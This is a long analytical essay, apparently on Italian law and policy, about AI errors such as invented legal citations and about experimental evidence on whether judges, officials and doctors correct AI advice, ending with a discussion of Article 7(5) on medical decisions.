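In February 2026 a judge in Siracusa looked up four Court of Cassation rulings that a lawyer had cited and found that they concerned other subjects and did not contain the quoted passages. According to Open's *Siracusa, avvocato sanzionato per aver usato quattro sentenze inventate dell’AI* (2026), the judge inferred, without needing an admission, that the lawyer had used a chatbot. He called this "the only remaining hypothesis" and treated the failure to check the citations as gross negligence. He imposed 14,103 euros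 in legal costs, the same amount in damages and 2,000 euros for a public fund. The loser usually pays the legal costs anyway, so the false citations accounted for about 16,100 euros of the total.

Judgment 23006 of the Corte di cassazione (2026), filed on 22 June, sets out the principle most fully. A man asked the courts to revoke a demolition order for an illegal building near Naples, and his lawyer cited three precedents for one argument. The appeal put the supposed principles in quotation marks, but none of the precedents dealt with the point. The Court attributed this to a hallucination, false content invented by an AI system, which had "probably" been used. It held that AI does not excuse the mistake, because the professional who drafts and signs an appeal keeps full control of it and full responsibility for its accuracy. Checking that the rulings existed and were relevant would have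 avoided the error.

The Court would have rejected the appeal anyway, but because of the false precedents it ordered the appellant to make a higher payment of 5,000 euros. The formal penalty for the lawyer's carelessness therefore fell on the client.

The best reply to the ANF is that these courts punished false content, and no report of the Oristano case mentions an invented precedent or a false fact. The lawyers cited authorities that could have misled the court and that their opponents had to spend time refuting, whereas the Oristano judge left in an embarrassing sentence that misled nobody. The proceedings also had different purposes. A sanction concerns the fault of the person who wrote the document, while an appeal decides whether the judgment stands. Overturning the judgment would have hurt the winning party rather than the judge, whose own fault is a matter for disciplinary proceedings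 and claims for damages.

Courts have not punished every lawyer who cited invented precedents. AteneoWeb's *Il Tribunale di Firenze grazia la citazione di sentenze inventate da ChatGPT* reports a 2025 case in Florence in which a lawyer said that a colleague in his office had found the precedents with ChatGPT without his knowledge. The court criticised the conduct but imposed no sanction because the other side had not proved any harm.

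The ANF could have chosen a better example. Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Sentenze scritte con l’aiuto dell’intelligenza artificiale, il pugno duro di Cassazione* (2026) describes a civil judgment from Patti, in Sicily, that reproduced several passages of a website article. The judge also cited two irrelevant rulings, one from Venice, with the wrong date, and one from the Court of Cassation. Errors of the same kind cost the Siracusa lawyer 16,100 euros. On 11 January 2026 the Messina Court of Appeal acknowledged that the criticisms affected part of the case but said they needed fuller examination, so it refused to suspend the judgment. It is not known whether the Patti judge used AI.

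In Siracusa, a judge inferred from a lawyer's false citations that the lawyer had used AI and been grossly negligent, and imposed a penalty in the same judgment. By contrast, a judgment containing a judge's false citations remained enforceable while the losing party kept paying for an appeal, which the Messina court had yet to decide.

Part of the complaint also holds in the Oristano case. The Court of Cassation makes lawyers answer for every line because a person who signs a document remains in control of it. The Cagliari court protected the judgment on much the same assumption, presuming that the judge had kept control until someone proved otherwise. The two positions are compatible only if a judge who fails to reread a text also has to answer for it somewhere. Pinna calls for judges and lawyers to have the same duties of transparency, checking and responsibility. Equal transparency would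 require judges to disclose their use of AI, so an appellant would no longer have to rely on a sentence left in by mistake to discover it.

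## Experiments on whether people correct a machine's advice

The Cagliari court presumed that a judge who uses a chatbot stays in control of the decision. Experiments can test how realistic such a presumption is by giving people wrong advice.

### When a human check reduces errors

Suppose a program gives wrong advice in a share *e* of cases, and each case has only two possible answers. A human reviewer corrects wrong advice with probability *d* and spoils right advice with probability *f*. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then:

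*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part counts the program's errors that the reviewer misses, and the second counts the errors she introduces herself.

A hypothetical benefits office handles 1,000 applications with a program that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Its officials correct 45 per cent of the wrong proposals and wrongly overturn 5 per cent of the right ones. They therefore fix 45 of the program's 100 errors but add 45 new ones by overturning some of its 900 correct proposals. The office still makes 100 wrong decisions, as many as if it had accepted every proposal.

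Review reduces errors only when *e·d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. In this office, officials would have to be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong proposal as a right one. If a new version of the program erred in only 2 per cent of cases, they would have to be more than 49 times as likely. A more accurate program therefore makes the human check harder to justify on accuracy alone, even if the officials are as careful as before.

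The formula gives all errors equal weight, though an office might accept a few benefits paid by mistake to prevent one wrongful refusal. There are also reasons besides accuracy to want a human decision, since a person can listen to an applicant and answer for the result. But anyone who claims that a human check makes decisions more accurate needs to know both *d* and *f*.

### Bank and personnel staff in Italy and Germany

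The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran an experiment with 1,411 bank and human-resources staff, about half of them Italian. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked them to choose whom to lend to or hire (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each also played a trust game, in which they received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, saw it grow to 300 and decided how much to return to the lender. The results showed how useful each applicant would have been to an employer or lender.

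The team then trained AI models to predict the results. A "generic" version used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each. Human-resources staff earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and bank staff earned more if the borrower had sent back more money. The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to work without AI, with the fair AI's grades or with the generic AI's grades. They told those with AI which kind they had, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

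Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, the professionals picked the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, despite the warning.

The professionals' reluctance to follow the recommendations led to worse results. In the full report *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) compare what the professionals achieved with what they would have achieved by following every recommendation.

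| Average result per chosen applicant | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank staff's own choices (units repaid on a loan of 100) | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| If bank staff had followed the AI | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Human-resources staff's own choices (sums solved) | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| If human-resources staff had followed the AI | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than if they had chosen applicants at random, and access to AI did not improve their choices. The comparison probably makes the software look better than it is, because the researchers trained the models on the same pool of applicants and did not test them on a separate group. Still, the formula shows how many errors indiscriminate overruling can add. If a program is wrong 10 per cent of the time and people overrule it 45 per cent of the time, whether it is right or wrong, 46 per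 cent of the final decisions will be wrong.

Without AI advice, the professionals chose women more often than comparable men, although 51 per cent had said they preferred male applicants. With the fair AI, the advantage for women disappeared. According to the conference paper, the generic AI led the professionals to discriminate against women instead. The detailed analysis in the full report is more cautious. It says that the generic AI reduced the disadvantage for men and that its grades for gender were only marginally influential. It shows a clear reversal against women among male professionals, but a weaker one among female professionals.

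The generic AI had a clearer effect on choices by nationality. It led the professionals to choose Italian applicants less often, and the change was larger among the Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians without it. People who reject almost half of a machine's advice can therefore still pass on some of its bias. The fair AI did not remove the German professionals' bias against Italians.

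The participants also had little insight into their own behaviour. Those who reported relying on the AI did not follow it more often than the others, and those given the discriminatory version rated it just as fair as the others rated theirs. An official's sincere statement that she formed an independent view is therefore weak evidence that she did.

#### What the interviews added

The team later interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with seven, all Italian. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They thought they could judge individual cases better than AI, and doubted that it could assess "soft" qualities such as interview performance. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule a recommendation, and complained that they did not learn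 whether their decisions had been right.

One German participant from banking described a workable version of such guidance, in which staff may depart from the system's assessment of a loan if they have spoken to the customer and can justify their own view. A sample of thirteen volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are, but their loyalty to the employer suggests that officials will put speed first if their office rewards it, whatever formal power they have to decide.

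#### Why the professionals failed to correct the AI

*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Commission's short summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. According to an earlier EU Policy Lab account (2024), the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", and Gaudeul and colleagues themselves diagnose algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to follow a machine even when it would do better than the person. Without these details, a reader could easily take the summary's conclusion as evidence of automation bias.

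The design also left the professionals little to contribute, because the researchers deliberately gave the AI only information that the professionals could also see, so nobody could correct it with a fact it lacked. A real recruiter can find such facts by telephoning a former employer or asking about a gap in a CV.

Evidence from actual recruitment is more favourable to people. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares three ways of finding candidates on a working recruitment platform: recruiters searching CVs, automatic matching and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer to both genders than the AI's, and more human deliberation produced fairer results. The jobs or recruiters may have differed between the three methods, so this is weaker evidence of causation than a randomised experiment, but it comes from people doing their normal work.

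### Public officials

Experiments with public officials suggest that people rely on AI more when it supports what they already believe. Gaudeul and colleagues summarize the research this way, citing studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on public-sector decisions and by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen on front-line officials.

Selective trust can do harm even if the overall figures look good. Suppose an official suspects that applicants from one neighbourhood often cheat, so she accepts the program's fraud warnings about them without checking but investigates its warnings about everyone else. She might correct the program's mistakes at a reasonable rate overall, while people from that neighbourhood get almost no protection from them.

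In practice, officials may very rarely disagree with a program. Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that they disagree with its estimate only 3.2 per cent of the time. The paper also cites a report that only about two in ten prisoners the system classed as high-risk went on to reoffend.

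These figures don't prove automation bias. The second leaves out the prisoners classed as low-risk, who may have reoffended much less often, so it doesn't give the system's overall error rate. Officials also need another person's approval to change an estimate. Some may agree with the system just to avoid that extra work, though a wrong score affects the prisoner in the same way whatever the official's motive.

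### Judges with risk scores

Most of the evidence on judges comes from the United States, where courts use scores to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear for trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research in *Man and Machine* and describe the first randomised field trial of such a tool, which covered 1,891 cases. The trial randomly selected the cases in which the court received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine factors. The judges who received it followed it 70 per cent of the time, but made about as many mistakes as those without it.

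*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), an analysis of the same trial by Ben-Michael and others, also found that decisions about cash bail would have been less accurate if the score or a large language model had made them without a judge. Human judgement was therefore worth keeping in that court, whereas the software alone would have done better than the Joint Research Centre's bankers. The advice did not make people's decisions more accurate in either experiment.

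Laboratory studies of lay people also found little deference. In one by Grgić-Hlača and others, participants changed their prediction in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing the computer's. Green and Chen found that advice made people more accurate, but they remained much less accurate than the algorithm. Stevenson and Doleac found that a sentencing tool's influence on judges in Virginia declined over time.

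Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from such results that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance and should ease lawyers' fears of automation bias. Frequent overruling is evidence against blind obedience, but it doesn't show that the recommendations judges overrule are the mistaken ones. In Virginia, judges who departed from the tool's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges and found that the results of overruling an algorithm can depend greatly on the judge. Some judges did better than the algorithm when they overruled it, apparently because they made good use of details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, partly because they jailed defendants with an address in another state, although this was a poor predictor of misconduct. In the formula, the freedom to disagree raises *d* for some judges and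 *f* for others.

### Judges with a language model

A judge can disregard a risk score without writing anything new, but replacing a chatbot's draft takes work. The best evidence on this kind of tool comes from Pakistan, where Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, tested JudgeGPT, an assistant based on the country's statutes and case law. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first received the assistant and training in how to use it, the second received the assistant but only a general course on law and technology, and the third took the general course without the assistant.

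Judges who received the specific training used the tool about four times as much as those who took the general course. Courts in a district with a typical share of such judges resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 per cent. Appeals fell slightly, and writing quality rose slightly on the researchers' measures, even though the judgments contained more text that looked machine-written.

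These results weaken the fear that giving judges a chatbot will inevitably make their judgments worse. However, the main findings cover output, appeals and writing quality, not how many of the tool's mistakes the judges caught. Appeals are an imperfect measure of missed mistakes, because a well-written judgment can discourage an appeal that would have succeeded.

### What helps people check

A promising method is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. Agudo and colleagues tested it on 150 lay people in Spain, who read witness statements in three invented criminal cases and judged whether the defendant was likely to be guilty. In the third case, the output of a supposed AI system contradicted the testimony.

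Of the participants who judged that case before seeing the AI's wrong answer, 66 per cent got it right, compared with 37 per cent of those who had already seen it. When the first group then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own, their accuracy fell to 43 per cent, not significantly above the 34 per cent that the other group had achieved with the AI's answer in front of them.

Only 25 of the 150 people agreed with the AI's wrong verdict, while 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, which neither the testimony nor the AI supported. A civil judge might make a similar compromise by awarding half the damages because a program contradicted her reading of the evidence. Statistics that count only full agreement with the machine would miss this influence.

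A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine more clear-cut cases, had much the same result. Participants judged more accurately before they saw wrong advice, but once they had seen it, only about 30 per cent in either group got all three misleading cases right. Correct advice had helped people in the first experiment but made no significant difference in the second.

Earlier studies found more lasting benefits when people decided first. According to Agudo and colleagues, Green and Chen obtained the most accurate predictions about defendants when people made their own estimate, saw the algorithm's, and then gave a final answer. Buçinca and others found that people choosing between meals followed wrong advice less often if they had chosen first, though some still followed it. The evidence therefore supports recording a first judgement, but not relying on people to stick to it. Agudo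 and colleagues suggest that the machine should give a second opinion after the human has decided, and that another person or a committee should settle disagreements.

A written first judgement would also show an applicant whether an official had changed her mind, which a log of times can't. If the official recorded "eligible" and then signed a refusal after seeing the program's answer, the applicant could ask why.

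Explanations are less promising, because they weren't enough to make people reject biased advice selectively in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. The AI showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so users of the generic version could see that men gained points for being men. They still followed its advice as often as other users followed the fair version's. Every AI user saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done worse without them.

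Feedback helps people make predictions, but there is less evidence that it helps them check a machine. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that lay people predicted reoffending fairly well when an experiment revealed the correct answer after each case, and considerably worse in studies that did not. Courts and offices can rarely give such quick feedback. A benefits official may hear about wrongful refusals when people challenge them, but those who wrongly receive money have little reason to complain. She would learn about only one kind of mistake and might become too generous.

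Offices could create their own feedback by planting errors. Suppose a supervisor adds 40 test files to an official's normal work, 20 with a known mistake in the program's proposal and 20 with a correct proposal. The share of mistakes the official corrects estimates *d*, and the share of correct proposals she overturns estimates *f*. Agudo and colleagues planted wrong advice only to measure how people react, so their experiments can't show whether planting errors makes anyone more careful. When the AI Act was still a proposal, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine called for the law to require tests of human oversight.

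More time probably helps people correct a machine's advice if the information they have can reveal an error. The recruiters who deliberated more produced fairer lists, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research that links automation bias to workload. But wanting to be right achieves little by itself. The Joint Research Centre's professionals said that being right mattered more to them than being fast, yet with the few facts they had, they chose no better than chance.

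Training can also keep people away from tasks whose results are hard to check. In Pakistan, the specific training moved judges towards asking JudgeGPT to improve or summarise text, and away from asking it open-ended legal questions. A judge can quickly see whether a clearer version of her own paragraph still means the same thing, but to check an answer about the law she has to look up the sources.

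### The case against relying on human oversight

Some critics think that human oversight policies ask people to do something they are bad at. Agudo and colleagues cite Green's argument that judging whether an algorithm's prediction is accurate is harder than making one's own. They also cite Wagner's description of "quasi-automated" systems, in which the human contributes almost nothing, and Ponce's warning that such a person can create a false sense of security. Agudo and colleagues themselves think that people tend to credit the algorithm when it succeeds but blame the human for poor supervision when it fails.

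The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists common assumptions behind such policies in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). These include that a decision is not automated if a human supervises the system, that the human has the authority to decide and a suitable way to override the machine, that people and machines work better together, and that explanations improve oversight.

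The experiments give good reason to doubt the last two assumptions, but they don't show that human review is useless. The American judge was more accurate than the score, and some of Angelova's judges improved on the algorithm's advice. The critics' arguments are strongest against a law that requires a human reviewer but ignores the reviewer's working conditions. The AI Act partly avoids this mistake by requiring that the people who oversee high-risk systems have the necessary competence, training and authority.

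### How far the results apply to Italian courts and offices

The hiring and lending decisions in the Joint Research Centre's experiment required predicting how strangers would behave, whereas an official who checks an application for help with rent has to find facts and apply a rule. If the program has counted a brother's loan as earnings, she may find the loan agreement in the file and can then correct the mistake with confidence. Her *d* could be much higher than the bankers' and her *f* much lower, but only if she opens the file.

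The experiment is more relevant to decisions that require a forecast, such as choosing which businesses to inspect for fraud. An Italian official making such a decision may have little information that the program lacks, and no quick way to find out which of them was right. The finding about employers' norms probably also applies to public offices, where officials work under managers and targets. It applies less directly to judges, because no superior is entitled to tell them how to decide a case.

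American research on risk scores has limited direct use in Italian criminal trials, because the rule against expert reports on a defendant's tendency to offend leaves little room for such scores. A judge who is willing to overrule a score may also still not rewrite a persuasive 15-page draft. Pakistan's JudgeGPT is closer to what Italian judges might use, but Pakistan's courts follow the common-law tradition, and the country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 22 in the European Union.

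Unlike the participants in the Joint Research Centre's and Agudo's experiments, Italian judges and officials have to give reasons for their decisions. Having to justify a decision might make people look harder at the evidence. That benefit could disappear if the program that gives the advice also writes the justification.

None of these experiments involved Italian magistrates or public officials. The Ministry of Justice could partly fill this gap by testing judges on closed cases whose files contain a clear answer. It could give some judges an AI draft at the start and others only after they had recorded their own conclusion. It could then plant an error in some of the drafts and count how many errors remained in each group's decisions.

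## Clinical studies of doctors working with AI

Medical researchers can study this kind of supervision more easily than the Ministry of Justice could, because a biopsy or later diagnosis usually shows whether a doctor was right. Doctors who worked with AI found more cancers in large trials, but in smaller experiments doctors often accepted AI advice they should have rejected.

Article 7(5) would leave the decision to the doctor in all these studies. She actually makes it only if her own judgement can still change the result, and the studies give some idea of when it can.

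### Trials in which AI improved care

The largest trial took place in Sweden's breast screening programme. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram (breast X-ray). Several countries struggle to do this because they lack experienced breast radiologists, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

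The researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this method or to standard double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sánchez's review of research on doctors and AI, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), presents them alongside the trial's earlier findings.

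| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The new method also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if its interval cancer rate was no more than 20 per cent higher than the old one's. The estimated rate was 12 per cent lower, with a margin of uncertainty from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The method therefore met the criterion, but the trial did not prove that it reduces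 interval cancers.

AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while the interval cancer rate was only about 0.2 per 1,000 lower. On these figures, most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some may be dangerous tumours that doctors caught early, and others may be tumours that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The AI group did have fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48), which is a hopeful sign.

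At least one doctor read every mammogram in MASAI, so the method fits Article 7(5), which sets no minimum number of doctors. However, the software had already determined whether a second doctor would read each one.

The main Italian evidence concerns colonoscopy, where software can mark possible polyps on the live video while a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Repici and colleagues randomly assigned 685 patients in Italy to colonoscopy with or without the software. Sánchez reports that doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8 per cent of patients with the software and 40.4 per cent without it. In a similar trial of 1,058 patients by Wang and colleagues, the rates were 29.1 per cent with the software and 20.3 per cent without it.

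In the Italian trial, the gain came mostly from adenomas smaller than a centimetre, and neither trial measured bowel cancer or deaths. Doctors using the software also remove more harmless growths. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports a 39 per cent increase in removals of hyperplastic polyps. These extra removals add laboratory costs and worry without preventing cancer.

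Later studies of routine practice were less favourable. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis and an international randomised trial in which the software did not help experienced doctors find more adenomas. A hospital that buys the software may therefore see a smaller gain than in the Italian trial, or none.

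AI can also help by alerting doctors sooner. In a trial at four American-style comprehensive stroke centres, software checked scans for blocked brain arteries and messaged the team. Sánchez reports that, among 243 patients, treatment to remove the clot began about 11 minutes earlier with the software. The trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

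*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared them. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

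*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller test of false alarms. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. On some scans, the software had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly with correct advice | Mammograms rated correctly with wrong advice | Brain scans rated normal without AI | The same scans rated normal with a false alarm |
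|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies. It seems to have protected readers completely against the false aneurysms, but that result is based on 30 readings per group. In the mammogram study, even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the advice was wrong.

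The mammogram figures compare results under wrong advice with results under correct advice, so the drop includes both the loss of useful help and the harm of being misled. Sánchez adds that the error rate, 12 in 40, was far higher than that of tools in clinical use and that no patient depended on the answers. Because the error rate was so high, nobody can use the study to estimate how many mistakes occur in a real clinic. But doctors might not resist a rare error any better, since they would have less reason to expect one.

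*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulated study, which did compare wrong advice with unaided work. The accuracy of its 223 health professionals rose greatly with correct AI advice and fell below its starting level with incorrect advice.

AI can also mislead doctors by failing to mark a cancer. Ten readers from the British National Health Service's breast screening programme examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, eye-tracking showed that the readers looked at these cancers less often and for a shorter time when the AI had not marked them. The study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of mammograms with many AI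 errors. Still, the eye movements suggest that some readers never properly saw the cancer, so they had no judgement of their own to compare with the AI's.

Doctors defer to people as well as to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, some from a supposed AI and others from a supposed human expert. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups. A hospital that replaces the AI with a senior colleague's opinion would not necessarily get more independent decisions, although Article 7(5) would no longer apply.

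### Doctors with language models

A chatbot can offer a doctor a complete diagnosis with reasons, whereas a mark on an X-ray only points to one place. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues tested whether this helps. They randomly assigned 50 doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine to solve written cases with either their usual reference works alone or those works and GPT-4. Experts graded the doctors' reasoning without knowing who had used GPT-4.

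The doctors' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little from using it. They may have asked poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression.

This result raises the question of whether Article 7(5) should leave the decision to the doctor even where the AI would do better. But a written case favours the AI, because somebody has already picked out the relevant symptoms and test results. In a consultation, the doctor has to get this information from a patient who may be frightened and forget to mention taking blood thinners.

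Other trials found more benefit. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' work on patient care tasks. The copilot study, published in 2026, tested an assistant that made suggestions during simulated consultations. It also found signs of overreliance.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which errors were deliberately inserted into AI advice. According to Sánchez, the 44 participating doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases with access to a language model. For half the doctors, the model's advice on three of the cases contained serious mistakes. These doctors reasoned less accurately than the others, although consulting the model was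 voluntary. Under the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the graders did not know which doctors had received the bad advice.

Doctors can therefore still be misled by AI after taking a course on it. The course may still have helped, because every participant had taken it and the trial couldn't compare them with untrained doctors, who might have done worse.

The doctors in Goh's study made too little use of good advice, and those in the planted-error trial accepted too much bad advice. Both mistakes are to be expected from people who can't easily tell good advice from bad. The bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also had trouble telling them apart.

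### Loss of skill

A doctor's right to make the final decision is less useful to her and her patients if she can no longer do the job without AI. Budzyń and colleagues looked for such a loss of skill in a 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced polyp-detection software, examining only colonoscopies that doctors performed without it. In these procedures, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) in the three months before the software arrived and 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) in the three months afterwards.

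One objection is that the patients were not randomly assigned. If doctors tended to use the software for patients who were more likely to have polyps, those left for ordinary colonoscopy would have fewer adenomas, and the detection rate would fall without any loss of skill. Budzyń's team adjusted for recorded differences and still found a decline, but Sánchez notes that changes in the mix of patients, the season or a longer trend could explain it. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also recommends a cautious reading.

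Pedersen and colleagues found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
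| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from where it had started.

The Norwegian study makes a lasting loss in adenoma detection as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower, after adjustment, once the software was in use. The Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds to a 12 per cent rise. Three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to show much about them individually.

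Pedersen and colleagues also point out that they tested doctors after taking the software away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. That would reassure a hospital that planned to give up its software, but few hospitals will do that. The Polish study is closer to the situation of a doctor who normally has the software and finds that it isn't working.

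In a third study, which lasted three years, Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection rates held steady after the software was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues accept this result with reservations, because doctors may have improved with practice over that time, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

### How average benefit can hide missed errors

The findings of the trials and the experiments can all be correct. Suppose 100 women with breast cancer attend screening, and the software marks 90 of the cancers and misses ten. These figures are invented but roughly match the sensitivity in MASAI and in the eye-tracking study.

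| | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found among the 90 cancers that the AI marks | 68 | 77 |
| Found among the 10 cancers that the AI misses | 7 | 4 |
| Total found | 75 | 81 |

A trial would correctly find that AI support raised detection from 75 to 81 per cent. The overall rate would not show that nine women gained a diagnosis while three lost one that the doctors would have made alone. As in the benefits office calculation, a program that rarely errs can make up for a decline in supervision.

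Whether the doctor still makes the decision herself can depend on whether the software marks a spot. If it does, she can look at the spot and judge for herself, as the endoscopist does before removing a polyp, but if it marks nothing, she may not look closely enough to form a judgement. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most where its output is quick to check, and that a fluent diagnosis is hard to check because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making it. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the contrast between the colonoscopy and GPT-4 studies.

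Individual doctors cannot detect some failures of AI programs. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alarms were false. Each doctor had seen too few alerts to work out those rates.

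Bias in a program can be hard to notice. An American program that picked patients for extra care used past medical spending as a measure of illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program selected too few Black patients. In a simulation by Obermeyer and colleagues, selecting patients by a direct measure of illness raised the share who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

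A doctor's right to overrule such programs case by case does little good. Article 7(6), which requires periodic checks of systems, and Article 7(2), which bans discriminatory criteria, are better suited to these failures, provided that a hospital or regional authority collects the figures.

### Mammograms that no doctor reads

In the MASAI trial, one radiologist instead of two read most mammograms. A screening programme could go further and let the software clear normal-looking images without a doctor reading them. The women whose images were cleared would receive an automatic letter saying that the test had found nothing and that they would be invited again at the next round.

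On its most natural reading, Article 7(5) forbids this. Telling a woman that she needs no further tests is a decision about prevention or diagnosis, which the article leaves to a doctor, with AI as a support. Those running the programme could reply that a doctor did decide, when she chose the score below which the software clears an image. The Council of State accepted a similar argument for the automated posting of teachers, where officials had fixed the rules in advance. But Article 7(5) "always" leaves the decision to a doctor, and a doctor who only set the threshold beforehand has formed no view about the individual mammogram.

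FNOMCeO, the national federation of the orders of doctors and dentists, favours a broad view of what is reserved to doctors. Its circular to local presidents on the new law, *Comunicazione n. 92* (2025), is headed "Art. 7 Atto medico" ("medical act"). In a motion of 20 February 2026, FNOMCeO (2026) cited the article as reserving diagnosis, prognosis and therapy exclusively to doctors. The motion opposed a plan, unrelated to AI, to let some nurses prescribe aids and devices, so the article is already being used in a dispute between professions. Article 7(5) hardly supports that use, since it concerns decisions made with the support of AI.

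The prohibition in Article 7(5) is probably not new for mammograms, given the European radiation rules. It matters more for photographs of the eye. Sánchez describes a trial of a program that looked for diabetic eye disease in 900 people without a specialist checking the images. The program correctly identified 87.2 per cent of those with the disease and 90.7 per cent of those without it. An Italian clinic could use it, but a doctor would have to make the decision on each patient.

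The article doesn't require that doctor to be an eye specialist. A general practitioner who can't interpret the photograph could confirm the program's answer. This would comply on the formal view of a decision, but it would give the patient very little protection. If the clinic insisted on a specialist and had none, the patient might wait months for an examination or go without one.

#### What women might gain or lose

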